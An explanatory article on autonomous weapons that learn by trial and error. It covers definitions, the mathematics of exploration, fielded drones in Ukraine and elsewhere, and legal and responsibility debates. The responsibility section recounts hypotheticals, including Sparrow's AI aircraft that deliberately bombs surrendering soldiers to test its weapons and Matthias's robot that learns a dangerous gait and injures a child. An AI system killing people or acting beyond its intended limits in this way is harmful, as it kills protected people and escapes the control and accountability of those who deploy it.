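# Should AI-controlled weapons be allowed to learn by experiment? Testing, sealed environments and deployment

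## What does it mean for a weapon to learn by experiment?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, such as naval guns that fire automatically on incoming missiles and, by most definitions, landmines. Some weapon systems depend on software that engineers train rather than write rule by rule. One way to train it is to let the software try actions, score the results and repeat whatever scored well.

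Developers commonly teach programs to play games by trial and error, but when a weapon learns this way, a trial can involve firing a shot. People disagree about whether developers should confine such trials to simulations and closed ranges, whether a weapon trained this way should be used in war at all, and whether it may keep learning once it is there. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the United States has had a written policy on them since 2012. The debate is difficult partly because people use both "autonomous" and "experiment" in several senses.

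### What makes a weapon autonomous

The usual definitions of an autonomous weapon are based on what it does. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes the process. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals, and the system compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, such as the radar signature of a class of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The user therefore does not choose the specific object the weapon hits, and probably does not know exactly when or where it will strike. This process does not require artificial intelligence. Mines fit the description, as do some "loitering" munitions, which circle an area until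 they detect a target.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The aircraft may fly itself for hours, but a person watches the video, picks out a truck and fires at it. The weapon would still not be autonomous if the radio link failed in the last seconds and an onboard camera kept the munition on that truck, because the definition excludes autonomy in navigation and in locking on to a target that someone has already defined. It also excludes decision support systems, which are software that sifts surveillance data and recommends targets to a human who decides whether to attack.

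American policy distinguishes three grades of autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects targets itself while a person watches and can override it. A fully autonomous weapon needs no further human intervention once activated. A weapon can move between grades without a change of hardware. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security, gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each engagement. The article also gives a harder case, in which a commander selects a formation of tanks as a group and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive.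 If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is no longer clear that a human selected the targets they hit.

The CCW GGE LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) is the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts negotiating in Geneva on "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). It uses the same three verbs: identify, select and engage.

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) attributes autonomy to particular functions rather than whole machines, using the military's division of an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A machine that tracks an object a human has already identified raises fewer worries than one that finds the object itself. Learning can also be limited to particular functions. A drone might keep learning how to save its battery in a headwind while its target recognition stays frozen, and an objection to learning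 in general would not account for this difference.

### How software learns

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) defines supervised learning as training on data that include the correct answer for each input. Engineers might collect 100,000 photographs that people have labelled "tank", "lorry" or "bus". The software predicts a label for each picture, and a procedure measures the error and adjusts the software's internal numbers to bring the next prediction closer to the correct answer. This cycle repeats many times. The engineers keep some of the photographs out of training and use them to test the result. During training, the software takes no action in the world and learns only from what people chose to photograph.

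Reinforcement learning has no answer sheet. The software takes an action, the environment returns a result, and a scoring rule that the engineers wrote turns the result into a number, the reward. Over many rounds the training procedure makes the actions that led to high rewards more probable. For a simulated interceptor drone the rule might give 100 points for stopping an incoming missile, take away one point for each second of flight, and take away 1,000 for leaving a permitted zone. (Words such as "choose" and "decide" are shorthand here for computing an output. Lundgren and Wood insist that machines only ever execute processes.)

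Unlike the photograph-sorter, a learner of this kind has to explore, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. If it always repeated the action with the best score so far, it would never find out whether another action would have done better. The simplest method fixes a small probability, usually written ε. At each decision, the software picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the best-known action.

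If ε is 1% and the system makes 5,000 decisions, the expected number of exploratory choices is 0.01 × 5,000 = 50, and the actual number will usually be between about 36 and 64. In the field, each of these is a real action that the system took because nobody yet knew how it would turn out, whereas in a simulation it is only an entry in a log. The first one is likely to come early in a mission. The probability of at least one exploratory choice in n decisions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 decisions and 95% after 300.

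How much this matters depends on what the system can do at random. Fifty random camera angles are a nuisance, but fifty random decisions about whether to fire are far more serious. Designers can exclude chosen actions from random selection. They can also lower ε, but then the system learns less. At 0.1%, the expected number of exploratory choices falls to five. If ten actions are available, five trials cannot cover them all, and the system learns next to nothing about most of them. Cleverer methods favour the actions whose value the software can estimate least well, which wastes fewer trials but still requires some experimentation.

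### Learning that stops and learning that continues

Offline learning ends before the armed forces field the system, so the fielded version is fixed. In situ learning, also called online learning, continues afterwards, so the system may behave differently in its third month of service than on its first day. In a common intermediate arrangement, units in the field record data, and engineers at home use the data to retrain the software and send out a new version as an update. This is best understood as a series of fixed versions, if somebody tests each one before release.

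In situ learning and exploration often go together, but they are separate. A recognition system that updates itself from new images in the field is learning in situ without trying anything out. A system that explored ten million times in simulation before its software was frozen does not explore in the field. A weapon that explores in the field and changes its own behaviour according to the results causes the most concern.

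Some scholars include learning in the definition of an autonomous weapon. In 2022, Taddeo and Blanchard required that the system be able to change its own internal states, and allowed that it might also change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that such a definition settles the question of legality by definition. They think a weapon that learns in real time almost certainly could not go through the testing that lawful fielding requires, so defining all autonomous weapons as learners in effect makes them all illegal. They would keep in situ learning as an optional label for a subclass, which they think states might well ban in advance. Their objection to the definition holds whether or not the law is that strict, because most of the autonomous weapons that armed forces have used, including mines, do not learn.

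### Two kinds of experiment

When a defence ministry talks about experimenting with a weapon, it normally means that people are testing it. Engineers or soldiers set up a trial to answer a question, such as whether a drone can tell a tank from a tractor in fog, then record what happens and write a report. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that the White House has since ordered the Pentagon to update, uses the word in this sense when it directs the military services to develop "experimentation strategies" along with doctrine and training.

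In the machine-learning sense of experiment, the system itself runs the trial. Its software chooses an action whose result is uncertain, and the result feeds directly back into the software. This can happen without a person having posed a question or watching the trial.

"Experiment" can mean that people test a weapon or that the weapon learns by trying things out, and either can happen without the other. Testers can learn a great deal from a month of firing a weapon at targets, even if its software is fixed and learns nothing. A system that explores on the battlefield is running trials without a human experimenter. Both happen at once when engineers let a system learn on a range and measure its progress, which is probably why using one word for both causes so little trouble in a laboratory. It causes more trouble in policy, where a government that promised "no experiments with autonomous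 weapons" might mean that its weapons will not improvise or that it will not test them.

### Four settings, by what an error can harm

An error in simulation harms nothing outside the computer. If a simulated missile hits a simulated hospital, the engineers restart the run. Harm can come only later, if the system learns a harmful behavior in simulation and nobody notices it before the system is deployed.

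A trial on a closed range uses physical machines in the open air, sometimes with live munitions. An error can injure staff, wreck equipment or send a projectile over the boundary. Most of the people within reach are there because of the trial and can prepare for it.

Once an armed force uses a fixed version in combat, an error can kill civilians, soldiers trying to surrender, or its own troops. But the weapon in use is still the one the testers examined. A fault will tend to recur under the same conditions, and engineers who find it can correct every copy. However, Colijn and Podar describe how a fixed version loses accuracy when conditions change from those in the training data, for instance when an army changes its uniforms. Their white paper argues against autonomous weapons, but this loss of accuracy also gives armed forces a reason to want weapons that keep learning.

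Learning in combat exposes the same people to behaviour that no tester has seen. The ICRC is particularly concerned about systems whose functioning changes after an attack has begun, so that they apply force in ways their users did not foresee. Copies of the same weapon may also come to behave differently from one another. For example, forty drones could each learn from different weeks of fighting and end up with forty different behaviours, even though they share a single test report.

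This order ranks what an error can reach, not how likely an error is or how bad the outcome will be in a given case. A fixed system in a crowded city could easily do more damage than a learning one that shoots at missiles over open sea. According to the ICRC, armed forces have so far used most autonomous weapons where civilians are absent, typically against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and almost always with a human supervisor who can step in. The ICRC says these practices are loosening.

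### The rules that govern an attack

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, apply to every attack. They appear in Articles 48, 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and the ICRC also regards them as binding customary law.

- Distinction: attackers must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives.
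- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm to be expected from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions: attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to avoid or at least minimise harm to them, which includes verifying targets and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

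The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. A trial on a range has no adversary, so these three rules do not govern it, though the duty to check the legality of a new weapon already applies during its development. The rules do govern an exploratory shot at an adversary in combat. The ICRC argues that each instance in which an autonomous weapon selects and engages a target counts as an attack, and that this attack begins when a human activates the system, though it concedes that views differ. If it is right, the commander must be satisfied before activation that every strike that might follow would be lawful, including any the software makes to see what happens. Proportionality makes such a shot especially hard to defend, because the military advantage must be concrete and direct, and a chance that the software will perform better later looks speculative.

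### What a restriction could cover

States could restrict exploration, testing, development or deployment, and the choice matters greatly. The American directive already treats several of these stages separately. Unless an exception applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

A limit on exploration would restrict how the software behaves. It could forbid a fielded weapon from trying out uses of force while allowing any amount of trial and error in simulation. A limit on testing would restrict what people do, and on its own it would be perverse, because an armed force that could deploy a weapon but not test it would discover its faults in combat. A limit on development would apply earliest, to laboratory work that has not yet left a computer, and it would have to separate weapons research from civilian work on similar software.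 A limit on deployment would leave laboratories and test ranges alone and apply once the system's actions begin to affect people who have no part in the trial. Either a limit on deployment or a limit on exploration in the field would cover in situ learning with exploration, but only the exploration limit would let an armed force keep using the same weapon with its learning switched off.

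## Which learning weapons are being tested or used now?

Engineers have trained combat software by trial and error in simulation and flown it in fighter aircraft, and both sides in Ukraine send drones into combat with software trained to recognize targets. None of the published accounts described here documents a weapon that went on learning by itself in combat. Most of these accounts come from manufacturers, the warring armies or analysts who interviewed both. The evidence for autonomy is much stronger for some systems than for others.

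*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems with AI or uncrewed functions, based on public data from 2019 to 2024, and marks 14 of them as deployed. The list includes Russian and Turkish attack drones, a Chinese patrol ship and American software that helps commanders plan. "Deployed" here means that an armed force uses the system, whether or not the system selects its own targets.

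### AI pilots in real aircraft

The best-documented case of trial-and-error learning is Centaur, an air-combat program made by the German company Helsing. Helsing says it trained Centaur by reinforcement learning for more than 500,000 flight hours to reach human-level performance, according to the trade publication GovConExec. The training took place in simulation and amounted to about 57 years of continuous flight.

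Centaur then flew in a real fighter, the Swedish Gripen E, three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Airframer reported that the flights took place over the Baltic Sea with a safety pilot on standby. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that on the third flight Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range, where pilots rely on radar and long-range missiles. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs they cut off the data normally received from other aircraft. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and signalled when the pilot should fire the simulated weapons.

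The aircraft flew itself, but a person still decided whether to shoot. The manufacturer's press release (Saab, 2025) describes the same arrangement. Saab's chief innovation officer, who is also a test pilot, said that a human pilot can no longer assume they will beat such an opponent. This is a manufacturer's claim, and three flights are too few to establish it.

Centaur is not in service. Helsing's engineers update it, and the accounts do not describe it changing itself in the air. Antoine Bordes, a vice-president of the company, called the ability to update the model one of the project's key successes. If the engineers test each update before a flight, Centaur is a series of fixed versions, as described in the previous section.

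The United States ran a similar test earlier, in September 2023, when its Air Force flew the X-62A, an F-16 modified to run experimental flight software, in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16. The software flew the aircraft fully autonomously while a pilot sat in the cockpit as a failsafe. Saab stresses that Centaur, by contrast, runs in a standard production fighter and is not confined to military test ranges. This shortens the path from trial to service, because an air force would not need to move the software to a different aircraft first.

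The Air Force has also been converting F-16s into test aircraft for larger trials, under a programme called VENOM. According to TWZ, the results will inform the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which aims to field hundreds or even thousands of uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. Because nobody on board can fire the weapons, the designers must either maintain a link to a person who authorises each shot or leave the decision to software.

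### Drones that steer themselves in the last stretch

In Ukraine, the most common combat use of trained software is to help first-person-view (FPV) drones follow a target. These are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from the onboard camera. The video link often fails just before impact because both armies place radio jammers around valuable equipment. Russia and Ukraine have therefore been working since at least mid-2023 on drones that can follow a target by camera, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025).

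*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, describes a widely used drone module called the VGI-9. The pilot enters a PIN, flies the drone to the area and searches the video for a target. If jamming interrupts the signal on the way, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. After confirming a target, the pilot switches on the lock, and the onboard computer steers the drone into the target, which can be moving at up to 80 km/h. The pilot can still make small corrections if the signal holds.

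A person chooses the target at every step of this procedure, so the VGI-9 is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module of this kind for about $50 to $100.

CSIS reports that this kind of guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones can do what would otherwise take eight or nine. The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone manufacturers, not from controlled trials, and the manufacturers have a commercial interest in the results. The ranges imply that strikes are 3.5 to eight times as likely to succeed with guidance as with an ordinary pilot, but only about 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely as with a highly skilled pilot, since operators told CSIS that such pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time. "Success" is also loosely defined, because crews expect the drone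 to hit within a "reasonable" radius, not at a particular weak point on a tank. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeated the figures from the same CSIS report in April 2026, so it is not independent evidence.

A Ukrainian government trial in 2026 provides firmer evidence, though from a test rather than combat. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* ("The drone finds and destroys the target by itself") describes how Brave1, the government's defence-technology platform, and the Defence Ministry tested seven companies' modules in a single scenario. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each team needed two hits in up to three attempts. Six of the seven passed and were recommended for purchase.

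The pass mark was not very demanding. If a module hits with probability p on each attempt, it passes with probability 3p² − 2p³. A module that hits 15% of the time would pass only about 6% of the time, so the trial does screen out poor ones. But a module that hits half the time has an even chance of passing, and one that hits 80% of the time passes about 90% of the time. Six passes out of seven suggest that the guidance works against a moving target in test conditions, but they do not confirm a hit rate of 70–80% at the front. Brave1 also claims that the number of hits with AI guidance has risen tenfold since the start of the year, but that number would also rise tenfold if crews flew ten times as many guided drones at the same success rate.

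The Russian equivalent is the Molniya, an attack drone made of foam and plywood. A later CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), explains that the operator locks on to a target and the onboard computer then follows a moving patch that stands out from its background. The software cannot distinguish a tank from a bus. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated drone that costs about ten times as much.

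Reports can easily overstate a weapon's autonomy, as they have with the Lancet drone. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that it "reportedly" identifies targets independently. Russian reports presented a video of a Lancet striking a fast naval drone as an example of AI guidance, but when Bondar asked Ukrainian technical specialists about the video, they thought the flight path looked like a human pilot's. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on an AI aid during the final approach, so by his account a person still chooses the target.

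### Drones that find their own targets

In March 2025 a CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar reported that no fully autonomous system was operating in Ukraine. Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* also reported her view that nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" there. By April 2026 she had concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded one.

The V2U drone carries a warhead of up to three kilograms and flies 40 to 60 km on batteries. Its computer, a commercial Nvidia module, reportedly runs YOLOv5, a publicly available network that detects objects in images. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile-phone networks, which could have connected them to an operator. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication.

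The missing modem is good evidence that nobody could steer these later drones after launch. It does not prove that they select targets, because a drone without a radio could also fly to a point chosen in advance. The evidence for target selection comes from the software and the drones' behaviour. Bondar cites a report that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. But this happened before the modems disappeared, so an operator could have redirected the group. The drones may recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, though Bondar describes this as inference. Much of the technical analysis also comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war. "Likely" therefore seems a fair description of the V2U as a whole, with stronger evidence for its independence in flight than for its choice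 of targets.

Ukraine may have a comparable weapon. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, relays a BBC report on a drone called the Hornet. Nick Brown, an analyst at the defence publisher Janes, said that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as the drones find them. It is unclear from Brown's description whether an operator approves each target. If not, the Hornet fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon at least as well as the V2U does.

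Other Ukrainian accounts are more cautious about the word "autonomous" but describe similar behaviour. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said that full autonomy was premature and that operators would remain necessary. But he also described a drone that an operator guides to an area and that, if the link fails, searches for and identifies the target independently. In that case, the software selects the vehicle within an area chosen by a person. He warned that on a 200 km flight an error could make the drone a danger to civilians or friendly troops.

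McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September, in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, that fully autonomous weapons did not yet dominate the battlefield. She thinks a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years. Attacks without infantry should not count as evidence that this has already happened. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using only ground robots and drones, but people controlled all of them remotely. President Zelenskyy announced in April 2026 that a similar force had captured a position, which also does not show that any robot chose a target.

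In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli, Libya, had attacked retreating convoys the year before with drones and other weapons. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, and described it as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. It did not establish that the Kargu-2s were in autonomous mode during those attacks, or that they killed anyone, though many news outlets presented the report as the first case of an autonomous weapon hunting people. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator gives the command. The episode shows that a weapon with an advertised autonomous mode was present in a war, but it provides no evidence of learning, since the panel described a drone that followed its programming.

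### Testing at the front and training on battlefield data

In Ukraine, weapons often go from the test range to the battlefield within weeks. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* says the war has allowed the country to test and deploy AI systems in battlefield conditions. In July 2025 Brave1 opened a scheme called Test in Ukraine to foreign companies, Reuters reported. A company sends its product and trains a Ukrainian unit online to use it, and the unit tries it at the front and reports back.

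In 2024, testers flew the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Shield AI, on a range against seven powerful jammers. The drone's software estimated its position without satellite navigation. Later that year, Ukrainian forces launched it about 40 km behind the front and flew it another 95 km into contested territory, where it found a battery of Russian air-defence missiles. It sent back the coordinates, and Ukrainian soldiers struck the battery with rocket artillery. CSIS describes both stages as parts of one demonstration, although the second was an attack in an actual war.

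Russian jamming defeated the X2 drone made by Skydio, another American manufacturer, in 2022. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine by 2024 and used what they learned to develop a replacement, the X10D, which is mainly a reconnaissance drone. Russia also uses results from combat to choose what to mass-produce. Volunteers built the first Molniyas in garages, front-line users tried them, and the state paid for large-scale production after the drone had proved effective. In all these cases people run the experiment and the drone learns nothing. But because the trial takes place in combat, a fault that a range test might have caught can harm civilians near the target.

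The front also supplies training data. Ukrainian engineers usually take a publicly available image-recognition model and train it on a small, specialised set of pictures so that it can run on a cheap chip. Some pictures come from social media and others from a company's own battlefield operations. Military authorities can also select relevant material from the Defence Ministry's larger collection and let companies train on it inside a protected military environment. *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (Breaking Defense, 2025) describes the same practice.

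Engineers have to repeat this training because the enemy adapts. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, and a model trained on last season's camouflage may fail to recognize newer camouflage. CSIS reports that engineers frequently retrain models on recent operational data for this reason. The models learn from this combat data on an engineer's computer.

### Software that recommends targets

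Reports of "AI weapons" in other recent wars often concern software that doesn't fire weapons. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a commentary by the lawyer Elliot Winter, discusses the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built to connect sensors, weapons and operators. Palantir's head of UK and European operations has called Maven "instrumental" to the American war effort in Iran. He works for the manufacturer, and his remark doesn't include how many targets the software proposed or how often it was wrong.

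Israel's Lavender, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues list as deployed, is also command software rather than a weapon. Such programs can contribute to many deaths if officers approve their suggestions without much thought. But they do not engage targets by themselves, so a rule about autonomous weapons would not cover them unless it was deliberately extended to include them.

Winter contrasts Maven with the Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026. The Bullfrog detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a gun at them. He presents it as an autonomous weapon already in the field, but automatic aiming alone doesn't show that it is autonomous, because a person may still have to authorise the shot. Because it targets drones, its mistakes are less likely to kill someone than a V2U's, though bullets that miss could still hit people.

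There is less evidence about weapons used in Sudan. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, a Reuters report (Le Poidevin, 2026), mentions concern about "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" used in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, but names no system. It therefore doesn't establish what any particular weapon in Sudan did without human involvement.

### Does any of them learn after fielding?

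The table below lists the main systems by setting. "None reported" means the published accounts describe no learning in the field, though some may still take place.

| Setting | System | Who or what selects the target | Learning after fielding | Main account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, then trial flights | Centaur | The pilot decides whether to fire simulated weapons | Not in service; engineers update it | TWZ |
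| Trial flights | X-62A | Mock dogfight with a pilot aboard as failsafe | Experimental aircraft, not in service | TWZ |
| Combat | VGI-9 | Operator | None reported | CSIS |
| Combat | Molniya | Operator | None reported | Bondar |
| Combat | Lancet | Probably the operator | None reported; the manufacturer appears to have retrained its networks | Bondar |
| Combat | Hornet | Software, within an area that people choose; human approval unclear | None reported; trained on footage from the war | Teslova |
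| Combat | V2U | Probably software | None reported; reportedly carries an already trained network | Bondar |
| Chosen for service | Bullfrog | Aims automatically; human authorisation unclear | None reported | JURIST |
| Learning in combat | No documented case | | | |

CSIS reports that the AI on Ukrainian battlefields is, for now, limited to basic object recognition and tracking. The same report says that reinforcement learning and similar techniques let a system learn from each operation and improve its targeting over time, but this passage describes what the technology could do and is not tied to a named weapon that updates itself between attacks. Learning is also different from what Simmons-Edler and colleagues call drift, a decline in performance after deployment that can affect a fixed model too.

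Most of these drones would also make poor learners because they explode on impact. Reinforcement learning requires a result, and the explosion destroys the drone's computer just as the result arrives. The drone could pass on what it learned only if it transmitted data before impact or another drone filmed the strike, and the later V2Us lack the radio needed for either.

The system closest to learning in the field is Mushtra-E, made by the Russian drone manufacturer Kronshtadt. It automates the retraining of an image-recognition network, from collecting and checking new pictures to sending the updated network back to the drones. Bondar reports that one configuration is for tactical units in the field, and that the system accepts only data from the user's own aircraft. Automation could help the drones recognise new kinds of camouflage sooner, but it would also leave less time to test each updated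 network. Mushtra-E learns from pictures and does not try out attacks, so it involves no exploration in the sense used here. Bondar found no public confirmation that Kronshtadt's AI software is in operational use, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

Weapons that survive their own attacks are better suited to learning in combat. A gun turret can record whether each burst hit, and a drone that drops a bomb and flies home can record whether the bomb hit. By March 2025, The Fourth Law was testing automatic bomb release in a laboratory, aiming to get the drone back after every mission.

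## Why restrict weapons that learn by trial?

No published account describes a weapon that learns in combat, so the case for restricting one is mostly about what it could do and who would be responsible. Critics make four main arguments: nobody can foresee the weapon's effects, nobody can fairly be blamed for them, the weapon may learn to do the wrong thing, and it experiments on people who never agreed to it. Many critics also object to any machine deciding to kill a person, whether or not it learns.

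### Effects that nobody can foresee

The ICRC bases its argument on what the law asks of the person who switches the weapon on.

1. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active, would be lawful.
2. Nobody can make that judgement without being able to predict what the weapon will do.
3. If the weapon's functioning can change through learning after activation, nobody can predict it well enough.
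4. So nobody can lawfully activate such a weapon.

The law forbids attacks that are indiscriminate in the circumstances, such as shelling a whole town to hit one barracks. It also forbids weapons that, in normal use, nobody can aim at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit. The ICRC thinks a weapon that keeps learning during an attack would probably fall under this second ban, which would make the weapon itself unlawful and not only particular attacks with it. It compares using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand or predict to "blind firing". In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president made a joint appeal on similar grounds, reported in Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). They gave a weapon controlled by machine learning as an example of one with unpredictable effects.

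A weapon can be unpredictable for several reasons. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* points out that all autonomous weapons are somewhat unpredictable, because what they do depends on their surroundings. Someone who lays a mine does not know who will step on it. An image-recognition network is also opaque, so engineers can measure how often it is wrong but may be unable to explain a particular mistake. If a weapon keeps learning after activation, the error rate that engineers measured earlier may no longer hold.

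The ICRC objects to weapons that are opaque as well as to weapons that change, but a commander using a fixed weapon can at least rely on a measured error rate. Artillery crews already rely on similar figures. They cannot predict exactly where the next shell will land, but they know how widely shells from that type of gun scatter.

Defenders of learning weapons can reply that the word "learning" covers too many different things. A gun that protects a ship from missiles, for example, might learn to correct its aim for the wind. Its designers have fixed its goal and the kinds of object it may fire at, and have limited the learned correction to two degrees either way. However long the gun learns, its shots stay within a known cone. If the commander knows there are no civilians in the cone, they can judge every possible shot in advance without knowing which correction the gun will learn. A gun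 that could learn to fire at new kinds of object would be very different. On this view, a weapon may improve at a fixed task within set limits but may not acquire new behaviour, though legal reviewers would have to decide what counts as new behaviour.

The bounds matter more here than the fixed goal. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias imagined an advanced version of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its walk to improve its performance. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a child. The robot has learned a dangerous new behaviour even though its goal has stayed the same. A speed limit that the learning process could not alter would have made the accident less likely, but only if somebody had thought to limit speed beforehand.

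Bounds are also most reliable when a simple, fixed device can check them, such as an angle, a line on a map or a time limit. "Fire only at tanks" is less reliable, because the software that recognises tanks may be the part that is learning. Unpredictability is therefore a strong reason to restrict weapons that can learn to attack different things, but a weak reason to restrict narrow adjustments like the ship's gun.

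The argument applies fully to weapons that learn in combat and partly to opaque weapons that no longer learn once deployed. It does not apply to simulations or closed ranges, where nobody is attacking an adversary and trials make the weapon's behaviour easier to predict.

### Harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame

Matthias starts from how people usually divide responsibility for machines. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for the results of normal use and the manufacturer for defects. If someone burns down their house with an ordinary candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns from its surroundings after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement, because nobody can write a manual for behaviour it has not learned yet.

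A philosopher, Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. Together their arguments run as follows.

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. Neither the maker nor the user has enough control over what a machine learns to do in service.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. So nobody is fairly to blame for some of the harm it does.
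5. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if typically nobody can bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
6. So it is wrong to fight with such a machine.

Matthias stopped at the fourth step. He called the result a "responsibility gap". He thought giving up learning machines was unrealistic, so he asked lawmakers and moral philosophers to find a way to deal with the gap.

Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. One motive he suggests is testing its weapons, which would make the bombing an experiment. The programmers can say that a system that learns from experience will make choices they did not foresee, and that they are no more responsible for those choices than parents are for what their grown children do. The commander did not control the choice either. Punishing the machine would mean something only if it could suffer.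 Sparrow nevertheless thinks somebody must answer for the deaths, because an army that kills without anyone taking responsibility treats its enemies "like vermin". The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened.

Neither argument fits the weapons in use today very well. Matthias wrote that reinforcement learning removes the separation between training and use, which makes errors in service unavoidable. That is true of one of his examples, a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office building, but not of Centaur, the AI fighter pilot, which did its trial and error in simulation. Sparrow's argument applies only to a machine that in some sense chooses its own targets for its own reasons. He accepts that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, the comparison with long-range artillery "may be close enough". The commander is then responsible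 for a stray strike, as they would be for a stray shell.

Simpson and Müller's *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) gives the most developed reply. Sparrow had compared his robots to child soldiers, who make choices but are not fully answerable for them. Simpson and Müller point out that it is clear who is responsible when child soldiers kill. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, abducted and armed children, and its leader Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Similarly, it is negligent to give a learner driver the keys to a car and let them drive alone, because an accident is foreseeable even if the particular accident is not.

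In an interview published by the Amsterdam Center for International Law (2024), a researcher applies the same reasoning to commanders, saying that they usually remain responsible because they decide whether and how to use a system. The researcher adds that a lot has to happen first. Schieman also argues, in *The Soldier's Share*, that existing moral ideas about war are enough to decide who is to blame for a wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon.

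Simpson and Müller accept a smaller gap. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a stated load and range of temperatures for a stated number of years. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability its "tolerance level". If a bridge meets the proper standard and a once-in-300-years flood brings it down, nobody is to blame. They argue that an army might likewise permissibly use a robot that wrongly attacks, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Nobody would be to blame for those deaths if regulators had set the right standard, engineers had met it and commanders had stayed within the permitted conditions of use. The risk to civilians must also be lower than it would be from an all-human army, and as low as the technology allows.

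This scheme works much better for a fixed weapon than for one that keeps learning. Simpson and Müller compare robots with the malaria drug mefloquine. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug is acceptably safe, so regulators count side effects across many patients before licensing it. This works because every patient takes the same compound. If forty drones have each learned something different, there is no single product to count errors for, and each drone may change again before anyone finishes counting. Whoever licenses or launches them does so without knowing whether they meet the standard, which looks like negligence by Simpson and Müller's own reasoning. The reply therefore identifies someone to blame, but it also gives that person a strong reason not to field the weapon.

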